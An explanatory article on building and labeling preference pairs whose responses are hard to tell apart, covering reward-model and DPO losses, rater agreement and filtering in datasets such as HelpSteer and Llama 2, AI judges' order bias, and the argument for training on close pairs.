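# Preference data with subtle differences: building hard-to-separate response pairs and learning from them

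## What makes two responses hard to tell apart

A large language model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but not very useful as an assistant. Developers then train it further, partly on comparisons in which a person, or now often another language model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the judgment make up a preference pair. The response that was picked is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response.

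Comparisons suit qualities that nobody can reduce to a rule. Most readers can tell which of two condolence letters is kinder, but few could define kindness well enough for a computer to check it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) places preference training alongside supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given responses, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference training deals largely with style and with human preferences too subtle to quantify.

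A subtle pair is a preference pair whose responses are hard to separate. Researchers measure this difficulty in at least four ways, which often give conflicting results. The differences between these measures matter because of what training does with a pair.

### Scoring responses with a reward model

The older method uses a reward model, a model trained on preference pairs to score how good a response is. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked responses, with each contractor ranking between four and nine for a given prompt. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Eight of those 36 pairs are adjacent in the ranking, so the procedure automatically produced close comparisons.

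The reward model learned from these pairs to give each response a single number. The policy, the language model that the developers wanted to improve, then wrote responses for the reward model to score. Reinforcement learning adjusted the policy towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

Turning "this one is better" into a number takes an assumption about how scores and choices relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has a close relative in chess ratings:

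$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that a rater prefers $y_1$. The function $r$ scores each response. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them.

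If one response scores 0.2 higher than the other, about 55 of 100 raters would pick the better one, since $\sigma(0.2)$ is about 0.55. If the scores differ by 3, about 95 would. One rater's verdict is therefore nearly reliable when the difference is 3, but hardly better than a coin toss when it is 0.2.

In practice nobody knows the scores beforehand. Developers have the labels and work backwards, by adjusting the reward model to lower this loss, averaged over all pairs:

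$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the reward model's parameters, $r_\theta$ its score, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Minimizing the loss makes the recorded labels as probable as possible. If the model scores the chosen response 3 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.05 and the pair barely affects training. If the gap is only 0.2 points, the loss is 0.60 and the pair's push on the score difference is more than nine times as strong.

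The loss does not take into account how far apart the two scores should be. Lambert notes that even when raters have scored the responses or said how strongly they prefer one, the most common practice is to keep only which response they preferred. A response that won by half a point then gets the same label as one that won by four. For any single pair, the loss keeps falling as the preferred response's score rises above the other's, however large the gap becomes. Conflicting evidence, from other raters of the same pair or from similar pairs, can keep the scores of a close pair close. If 55 labels in 100 favor one response and 45 favor the other, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by 0.2, a small difference that correctly reflects the nearly even split. With one label per pair, the conflicting evidence has to come from other pairs.

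### Training the policy directly

Reinforcement learning against a reward model is laborious. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which avoids it by training the policy directly on the preference pairs.

They began from the same goal as before, a high reward with a penalty for drift. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model produces response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, which is normally the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy then has an exact form:

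$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words, take the reference model and multiply the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. The term $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every response the model could conceivably write, which is hopeless. But the equation also runs the other way, from policy to reward:

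$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \dfrac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model looks only at the difference between their rewards, and in the difference the troublesome term cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, the score that DPO assigns to a response:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

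where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $\theta$ now stands for the policy's own parameters. Put that in place of the reward model's score, group the terms by model, and the earlier loss becomes the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\Big[\log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)} - \log \dfrac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\Big]\Big)$$

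again averaged over all pairs. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an implicit-reward difference of 0.2 means that the chosen response has become about seven times as probable, relative to the rejected one, as it was under the reference model. A difference of 3 takes a factor of about ten trillion. That is less absurd than it sounds. The probability of a whole response is a product over its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model writes one at a time, and a shift of about 10% on each of 300 tokens is enough.

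At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero, the predicted preference is 50% for every pair, and pairs with obvious differences get the same weight as pairs with subtle ones. Rafailov and colleagues showed that each pair's weight in the update depends on how wrongly the implicit reward orders it. As training continues, pairs that the policy learns to order correctly therefore lose weight, while pairs that it keeps getting wrong still count heavily. The loss also depends only on how far the chosen response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less probable, which researchers call likelihood displacement.

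DPO and related methods are still common, mostly on data judged by a strong language model. Some developers skip the judging. According to Lambert, the chosen responses for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 come from a 32-billion-parameter model, and the rejected ones come from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family.

### Four kinds of closeness

Two responses can be close in quality but very different in content. For example, a request for a short essay on why people should learn to cook might get one response that argues from household budgets, with figures, and another that describes a grandmother's kitchen. The two essays share hardly a phrase, but a fair reader might give each of them eight out of ten. The quality gap, which papers also call the margin, is the difference in score between the two responses in a pair, and in this example it is zero.

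Small rating gaps are common in preference data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that roughly half the pairs in each of two widely used datasets differed by less than one rating point. Language models rated the responses in both datasets, which were UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 pairs, and a smaller one from the company Argilla, with about 7,000.

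Where a dataset has no ratings, a reward model can supply the scores. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same set of dialogues from Anthropic, each time in a different order, and averaged the differences between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. When a user wanted help with a running routine, the chosen response asked what kind of running and the rejected one asked what kind of programme. The average difference was 0.0027, which under Bradley–Terry gives the chosen response an almost exactly 50% chance of being preferred. The average difference was 9.16 when a user wanted a singer's home address and the chosen response refused while the rejected one gave an address.

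Two responses with a gap near zero can still differ in particular qualities. Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that a rater weighs helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, then has to combine these into one label. One of the cooking essays may be livelier and the other better argued, so that the differences offset each other.

Two responses can have nearly identical wording but differ greatly in quality. For example, when asked how often an adult can take paracetamol, one response might advise two 500-milligram tablets every six hours, while the other gives the same sentence with "two hours" in place of "six hours". The first dose comes to 4 grams a day, the usual adult maximum, and the second comes to 12 grams, which can destroy the liver. A competent rater who notices the difference would easily choose the first response, but a hurried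 reader may miss it. In DPO training, the two responses have identical probabilities up to the word that differs, and these cancel in the loss, so the entire signal comes from that word and whatever follows it.

The obvious way to measure closeness of wording is with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts lie near each other. Pang and colleagues compared the embedding distance between two responses with the gap in their ratings and found a negative correlation, meaning that pairs with small rating gaps tended to lie further apart. They called this counter-intuitive and suspected the embedding model was at fault. A test reported in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) suggests they may be right. It used 875 statements of opinion, each matched with one text that kept its vocabulary but took the opposite stance and another that kept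 its stance in different words. Three of the embedding models placed the text with the opposite stance nearer to the original in 70 to 95% of cases. These texts were opinions rather than answers to prompts, so the result carries over only loosely. Whether Pang and colleagues' correlation is real or comes from a flaw in the embedding model, distance in wording cannot be used to measure difference in quality.

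Suppose someone has lent their brother money and asks whether to bring it up. One response says yes, this week, and gives a sentence to open with. The other spends four paragraphs on the relationship before suggesting patience. Of ten raters, five give the blunt answer a 5 and the patient one a 2, and the other five do the reverse. Both responses average 3.5, so by their averages this pair looks just like the cooking essays, even though none of the ten raters found it hard to choose between them.

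Pairs like this occur in real data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels in two datasets and found raters with significant preferences for opposite responses in 11% and 15% of pairs. In one example, raters disagreed over two answers to a question about whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace, one 356 words long and the other 53. The Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish this kind of disagreement from indifference. Ten indifferent raters who guess and ten committed raters who split evenly both produce labels at 50%, which implies a score difference of zero. Trained reward models don't reliably learn that zero difference either. Zhang and colleagues found that their models separated the responses in divided pairs about as decisively as in pairs where the raters agreed.

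Asking the same rater twice helps to tell the two situations apart. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow from survey research the idea of a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to respond. Their example is a rater who gives wildly different marks to a routine greeting. If that rater saw the same item a month later, the answer might well change, whereas the people who wanted the blunt advice about the brother would probably want it again. Most preference datasets don't include repeated questions, so this check is rarely possible afterwards.

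The last kind of difficulty depends on both the pair and the model. Suppose a prompt asks for the average speed of a driver who covers a route at 60 kilometres an hour and returns at 40. One response divides the total distance by the total time and gets 48. The other explains in confident, tidy steps why the answer is 50. The responses differ clearly in quality, since one is right and the other wrong, and raters who do the calculation will agree. But a small model may keep giving the wrong solution the higher implicit reward, while a larger one ranks the pair correctly right away. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) describes pairs like this as low in "preference clarity". It uses a language model to grade the clarity of each pair of solutions, and the grade is low when the rejected solution follows a sophisticated but flawed line of reasoning.

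Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured this difficulty without a judge. They trained a model by DPO on half of a dataset, computed its loss on each pair in the other half, and counted high-loss pairs as difficult. They also recorded how many training steps a model needed before it ranked a held-out pair correctly and kept doing so. The two measures agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93. Across 40 runs, ten for each of four models from 2024 or earlier, the same pairs tended to be learned late.

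High loss on a pair can come from a wrong label, but it can also come from a limit in the model. When Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, training on them did as much damage as before. This rules out a set of mostly wrong labels but not an even mixture, since reversing a set that is half wrong leaves it half wrong. Their comparison of model sizes is better evidence for a limit in the model. Models with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, and models with 14 billion did best on the easiest 81%. The labels were the same, so the larger models could learn from some pairs that were too hard for the smaller ones.

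The four kinds overlap. A one-word difference is easy to miss, and when raters are divided, the average gap between responses shrinks towards zero. This is probably why papers conflate the kinds. Oprea and Bâra describe the signal in preference data as weak, noisy and highly subjective. Pang and colleagues select pairs with small rating gaps, call them ambiguous, and suggest that they disrupt training because the two responses are nearly identical. Their measurements give this explanation little support, since the small-gap pairs were, if anything, less similar than the others. A finding about one kind of closeness needs separate evidence before it can be applied to another.

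### Four positions

Subtle pairs cost more to label and can misdirect training, yet a model in use must often choose between responses that are just as hard to tell apart. Researchers disagree about whether to include such pairs in training data and, if so, in what form.

Some would train on pairs that are hard to tell apart because real use requires it. Others would leave them out. Gao and colleagues, for example, drop the pairs that are too hard for a given model. Pang and colleagues keep the pairs with small rating gaps but change the training rule for them. The last option is to construct pairs whose two responses differ in one known respect.

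## Why subtle pairs are hard to collect and label

Collecting and labeling close pairs involves choosing prompts, sampling two responses to each, writing guidelines, gathering ratings, and checking and filtering the results. Every step is harder when the two responses are similar. These difficulties usually aren't visible in the finished dataset, because it records only which response won.

### Prompts, responses and guidelines

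Easy prompts yield plenty of close pairs, since most models answer them well, but these aren't always the pairs a developer needs. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected 40,476 pairs for NVIDIA, using prompts that people had typed into chatbots. Raters had to flag and skip any request for medical, legal or financial advice. They would probably have skipped a question about paracetamol doses, although a one-word difference matters more there than in almost any other answer. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark of 2,205 pairs in seven languages, favored instructions whose responses a non-expert could assess and excluded examples that called for extensive fact-checking.

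The developer then needs two responses that are similar but not identical. Such pairs are more likely when both responses come from similar models. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) found many more similar pairs in Anthropic's dialogue data, whose responses come from one family of models, than in UltraFeedback. It measured similarity with embeddings, which reflect wording and topic more than quality.

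Responses also become closer in quality as models improve. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. To keep the responses varied, Meta drew the two in each pair from different variants of the model and changed the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The share of near-ties still rose sharply as the models improved, because raters increasingly had to choose between two good answers. The batches also grew, and the last three contain 45% of all the comparisons.

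A developer who wants close pairs has to estimate how close two responses are before anyone has rated them. A reward model can do this, but it is least reliable on close pairs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) found that its reward model was less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored highly. It offers three explanations: sophisticated responses may be harder to compare, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. A developer who selects pairs with a small predicted score gap will therefore get some that the reward model misjudged, along with real near-ties. The developer can avoid this problem by making a small edit to one response to produce the other.

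Guidelines matter more as the gap between two responses shrinks, because raters fall back on them when their own impressions don't favor either response. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant and didn't expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work.

The HelpSteer3 guidelines are much stricter. They rank overall helpfulness above correctness, correctness above clarity, and clarity above length. In one example, the user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. A response that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that names England and gets both right, since the user asked about the winner.

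Under the guidelines, raters should slightly prefer the shorter response when two seem tied. This makes labels more consistent but also biases them toward brevity. Ten raters who see no difference in quality will all choose the shorter response, and a reward model trained on their labels can't distinguish these tiebreaks from preferences based on quality.

### How often raters agree

Two agreement rates from 2022 are useful as history. Raters choosing at random between two responses would agree 50% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of about 320 pairs. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Shen and colleagues cite that figure alongside 76% for summarization.

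The 63% is worse than it looks, because the crowdworkers had already rated their preference on each of these pairs above the weakest option on the scale. But Bai and colleagues suspected the sample was unusually hard, since their reward model also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

An average agreement rate such as 73% reveals little about close pairs. It could arise if opinion on every pair split about 84 to 16, or if raters were unanimous on 46% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 54%.

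Reported agreement is much higher for more recent datasets. Three to five people rated each HelpSteer3 pair, with specialists for science, coding and languages other than English. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The weighting penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. However, they calculated kappa after removing outlying ratings and pairs with large disagreements.

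Such filtering can greatly raise measured agreement, as it did for the dataset's predecessor. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five people to rate each pair from −3 to 3, where the sign shows which response is better and the size shows by how much. The raw ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.489. The researchers kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those lay more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. They then averaged the three ratings, rounded to a whole number, and dropped the 22% of pairs that came out at zero, which raised kappa to 0.878. The two exclusions together removed about 30% of the pairs.

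Keeping only the three most similar ratings can hide disagreement about close pairs. Suppose each rater slightly prefers one response, so every rating is −1 or 1. If three people rate the pair and split two to one, the average rounds to zero and the pair is dropped. If five people rate it and split three to two, the three most similar ratings are identical, so the pair is kept and appears to have unanimous support, even though opinion was more evenly divided than in the first case.

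HelpSteer3 uses the same method, so its 0.89 measures agreement among the surviving ratings, and raw agreement between its specialists may be much lower. PRIMEAPE, published in November 2026, can't provide a raw agreement figure because one person labeled each pair and another reviewed the work, leaving no independent labels to compare.

### Accuracy by strength of preference

Llama 2's data gives a more direct view of close pairs because Meta's raters chose the better response and then said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and measured how often each picked the same response as the rater at each of these four levels.

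| Reward model and test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |

On the closest pairs, both models did only slightly better than chance, but the labels may be at fault rather than the models. If 55 of 100 raters prefer one response, even a perfect reward model, which always picks that response, will match a single rater's label only 55% of the time. A score of 54.7% could therefore come from a poor model tested on good labels or from a good model tested on labels close to chance. Touvron and colleagues note that human raters also agreed less on similar responses, which suggests that the labels explain at least part of the drop in accuracy. Telling the two explanations apart requires several independent ratings of each pair.

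### The cost of certainty

The number of ratings needed rises very quickly as a pair gets closer. Let $p$ be the share of all potential raters who prefer the more popular response. The number of votes needed to tell this preference from an even split is approximately

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.25} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test would find a preference in a truly even pair 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real preference of size $p$ 80% of the time. For close pairs, the result depends mostly on the denominator, so halving the margin above 50% roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

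| Split of opinion | Bradley–Terry score difference | Votes needed | Majority of five is right | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52/48 | 0.08 | 4,900 | 54% | 50% |
| 55/45 | 0.20 | 780 | 59% | 51% |
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 190 | 68% | 52% |
| 70/30 | 0.85 | 47 | 84% | 58% |
| 80/20 | 1.39 | 20 | 94% | 68% |

The majority vote of five raters is right if it picks the response that most potential raters would pick. Five raters per pair is a lot for preference data, and their majority is usually right when potential raters would split 80/20. When the split is 55/45, the majority is wrong about four times in ten, and about 270 raters would be needed for it to be right 95% of the time.

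PRIMEAPE's annotators earned an average of $25 an hour and spent 12 minutes on each pair, so each judgment cost $5. At that rate, the 780 votes needed for a 55/45 pair would cost $3,900, while the 20 needed for an 80/20 pair would cost $100. The annotators compared each pair on five criteria and explained every choice. Votes without that extra work would cost less, but at one minute each, 780 of them would still cost $325.

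Nobody would pay for 780 votes on every pair in a training set, and it would probably be a mistake. A reward model also learns from similar pairs, so it may learn more from 780 votes spread over 780 pairs than from 780 votes on one. The expense is easier to justify for a test set, because errors in its labels limit the score that even a perfect model can reach. Averaging the scores of ten reward models, as in the study of Anthropic's dialogues, costs far less, but it measures what models learn from existing labels rather than what people prefer.

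### Rules for close calls

Raters can't be certain about most pairs, so projects need a rule for what raters should do when they can barely choose. The simplest rule comes from an early Anthropic project, in which Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers indicate how strongly they preferred a response, discarded every comparison with the weakest preference, and treated all the remaining comparisons the same.

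This rule removes pairs that raters found close, which are not necessarily the pairs with unreliable labels. It keeps a crowdworker's confident preference for a well-written but false answer, and discards a correct judgment that one answer is slightly better. The rule also removes close pairs from the test data, so the resulting accuracy doesn't measure how a reward model handles them.

HelpSteer2 recorded how strongly raters preferred one response but didn't let them call two good responses equal. Wang and colleagues wanted to keep raters from avoiding a choice and make them look harder for small differences. Some evidence suggests this worked. The same raters had also scored each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores, the comparison still produced a winner after filtering. The researchers take this as a sign that comparisons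 can separate responses more finely than individual scores.

But random guessing could produce a similar number. If raters had no preference and picked "slightly better" in a random direction, the filtering rule would give a winner to 25% of pairs with three raters, 62.5% of pairs with four, and all pairs with five. So we can't conclude from the 45.5% alone that the raters saw real differences. Asking new raters about the same pairs would be a better test.

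Strength ratings also depend on who gives them and what is being rated. In HelpSteer3, ratings for general, science and coding prompts cluster around "better", while ratings for other languages cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies supplying the raters may have trained them differently, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, were easier. Neither explanation is enough by itself. The coding prompts came from the same older collection, yet their ratings cluster around "better". HelpSteer2 used both that collection and the company that supplied HelpSteer3's coding raters, yet its ratings cluster around a tie. Whatever the cause, "slightly better" may not mean the same thing in different parts of a dataset.

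Allowing ties lets raters report that they see no difference. In PRIMEAPE they did so for 13.8% of judgments of overall quality, 72.4% of judgments of truthfulness and 94.6% of judgments of safety. But raters may not share a threshold for calling a tie. Ties in overall quality ranged from 2.0% in Hindi to 33.5% in Urdu, and ties in naturalness ranged from 2.5% in Hindi to 95.1% in French. Instructions were much the same across languages, and although the responses differed, those differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap in naturalness ties. Ties also don't fit the usual training loss, which needs a winner, so many projects would have to discard them or change the loss.

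Labeling each criterion separately shows trade-offs that a single overall label would hide, even if it allowed ties or recorded the strength of the preference. In 10.2% of PRIMEAPE's pairs, the annotator preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another.

Written reasons help a reviewer check whether the rater noticed the relevant difference. If someone prefers the safer paracetamol answer because it "sounds friendlier", the label is correct, but the reason suggests the rater missed the safety difference. Training on the reasons did not help in HelpSteer2. A model that learned to write a full justification before naming a winner scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a test of reward models. The same kind of model scored 90.0 when it learned only to name the winner, and a conventional reward model that used the strength ratings scored 92.7.

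Experts should help most when the difference is a matter of fact. A programmer can find a bug that a general rater would miss, and 62.4% of the explanations for HelpSteer3's science pairs mention correctness or something close to it, against 49.4% overall. Expertise is less useful for personal questions, such as whether someone should ask their brother for money back. The agreement figures don't show any advantage for specialists. Weighted kappa was 0.894 for science, 0.897 for coding and 0.896 for general prompts, where entry requirements were lower. But the tasks differed, and the filter would have hidden much of any advantage.

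### AI judges

Using a language model as the judge removes most of the cost. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*, the most expensive of which cost $5 per million input tokens. At about four characters per token, that judge could read an average HelpSteer3 pair and its preceding conversation for less than a cent. Repeated votes therefore cost very little, but they have other problems.

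Subtle pairs are hard to label partly because a judge may give different verdicts on the same pair. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) deliberately chose 29 pairs of good responses that were hard to separate, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten. Two small OpenAI models judged each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the model's own majority, and for 28% of the pairs the rate was above 20%. The median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, so a minority of pairs accounted for most of the reversals. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the responses, so the reversals reflect both randomness and sensitivity to order.

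A majority vote needed 11 repeats of the judge to match the 50-vote result 95% of the time. These repeats can't replace hundreds of human votes, however many the developer runs, because they measure what the judge tends to choose rather than what people prefer.

Order effects are easier to isolate. Mikhailov and colleagues gave each pair to 12 judges in both orders, and on average the judges gave the same verdict 64.8% of the time. The most consistent judge, Claude Sonnet 4, did so 87.4% of the time, and the least consistent, a small Qwen model, 31.1%. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports, citing work from 2024, that order effects are strongest when the difference in quality is small.

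Newer judges are less affected by the order of the responses, though not uniformly. Norman and colleagues compared 16 judges on MT-Bench, where people chose the response they preferred, and JudgeBench, a harder set where one answer is objectively right. The median share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, but for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from February 2026, it fell by about 40%. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those models might do better in normal use. JudgeBench doesn't sort its pairs by closeness. Its pairs are difficult because the judge has to work out which answer is right, as in the average-speed problem, so the results may not carry over to two equally good essays.

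A correction for order bias has to be specific to both the judge and the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared judges on pairs of summaries and found 908 cases where the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's answer. In 794 of them, the model chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such cases, and its preference for one position was much weaker. On MT-Bench, however, Norman and colleagues found only a slight order bias in Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o-mini mostly favored the first response in PRIMEAPE and the second in *BayesJudge*.

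The usual remedy, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends among others, is to ask the judge in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This works well against a judge that always chooses the same position, since every such verdict becomes a tie. It works less well against a judge that guesses randomly, because the two guesses will name the same winner in half of all cases and enter the dataset as consistent labels.

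Consistency can also be misleading. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability of any judge, 0.992, but chose the response in the same position in about 69% of its verdicts. A developer who only repeated the question with the responses in the same order would have missed this bias and thought the judge was excellent.

Even strong judges have trouble with ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice on 84.9% of MT-Bench pairs, but its kappa was only 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but even if chance alone produced 50% agreement, correcting for it would still give a kappa of about 0.70. Ties probably account for much of the remaining gap, because the 84.9% excludes pairs that people called ties, while the reported kappa apparently includes them.

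Mikhailov and colleagues saw the same weakness more directly, since their judges chose ties far less often than people did. A vote among the five best judges did slightly worse than the best judge alone, because the five tended to make the same mistakes. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five agreed on a verdict that differed from the human annotator's, and in 57% of those cases they picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie.

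## The case for training on subtle pairs: real use presents close choices

Close pairs are expensive to label, and neither people nor language models judge them reliably. The argument for training on them is that a reward model has to rank similar responses when it is used. In reinforcement learning, it scores several of the policy's responses to the same prompt. In best-of-*n* selection, it scores *n* responses from a model, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. In both cases, one model wrote all the responses to one prompt, so they tend to be similar. If the reward model's training pairs all set a careful answer against a rude or rambling one, it hasn't been trained to choose between two careful answers.

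The argument is weaker for DPO, which has no separate reward model to apply later. Some selection methods go further than the argument requires and favor pairs with small gaps. The Llama 2 team took the opposite view, that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most.

### Ranking one model's samples

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out a mismatch between how developers test reward models and how they use them. Benchmarks contain a wide mix of responses, whereas reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to what the current policy writes. A high benchmark score may therefore reveal little about how well the reward model ranks the policy's responses. Training data is often closer to actual use, because developers most commonly make pairs by sampling several responses from one model (*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference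 Data*, 2026). The concern about mismatch applies more strongly to datasets that pair a strong model's responses with a weak model's.

How similar one model's samples are depends on the measure. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with an embedding model. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, while randomly matched responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Random matching is a weak baseline, because any two answers to the same prompt share a topic. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20 to 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas also exceeded 0.8. The original study's same-prompt pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared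 topic doesn't explain all of the similarity.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no embeddings. They collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. Of these, 604 compared time to a river.

There is good evidence that the samples resemble each other in wording and content, but the argument depends on their being close in quality, which will vary with the task. Two paragraphs that both describe time as a river can differ greatly in how well they are written. On a mathematics problem, the same model may get the answer right on some attempts and wrong on others.

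There is better evidence that reward models struggle to pick among several decent responses. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on sets of four responses that differed in style rather than correctness. The best model picked the right one 49% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each response, and found that reward models matched human ratings less well when responses were comparable in overall quality but people's preferences differed. Some of that shortfall must come from the disagreement itself, since a single score can't match the ratings of people who want different things.

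A result from image generation suggests how the problem can arise. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) found that models trained to score an older, lower-quality set of images gave most newer, high-quality images the maximum score. The models had learned to recognize bad images but could not rank the good ones.

A reward model that has learned to mark down answers full of false claims might also mark down an answer with just one, even without training on pairs that differ by a single false claim. The argument from use depends on this transfer being poor, which needs testing for each kind of difference. Transfer seems plausible from many errors to one, but not from rudeness to a wrong dose of paracetamol.

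Razin and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum ten times as long. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a reward model whose scores varied more sometimes trained a better policy than the true reward did.

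The case for subtle pairs is less clear when raters are almost evenly split, because a correct reward model then gives the two responses nearly equal scores, which leaves the policy little to learn from. Best-of-*n* selection avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

### How often users face a close choice

Side-by-side votes give a rough idea of how often people see no winner. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors write a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models, and vote for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. About 19% were ties and another 17% judged both responses bad. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that roughly 30 to 40% of votes were draws in three datasets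 from the same platform, covering text conversations, web search and questions about images.

Many of the ties that make up a third of all votes may be cases where the choice hardly matters, which would weaken their support for the argument. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts behind 3,000 votes. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. If someone asks for the capital of Australia and both models answer Canberra, the voter will call it a tie, and a reward model has nothing useful to learn from the pair. The gap between the two models' overall ratings had almost no effect on the chance of a tie.

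The votes also miss cases that the argument depends on. Visitors can't say they barely preferred one response, so near-ties count as ordinary wins. A voter who overlooks a false claim may record a tie, or even vote for the response that contains it. The arena usually compares two different models, whereas a reward model in training compares samples from a single model, which are probably harder to separate. The tie rate could therefore be higher or lower than the rate at which small differences matter.

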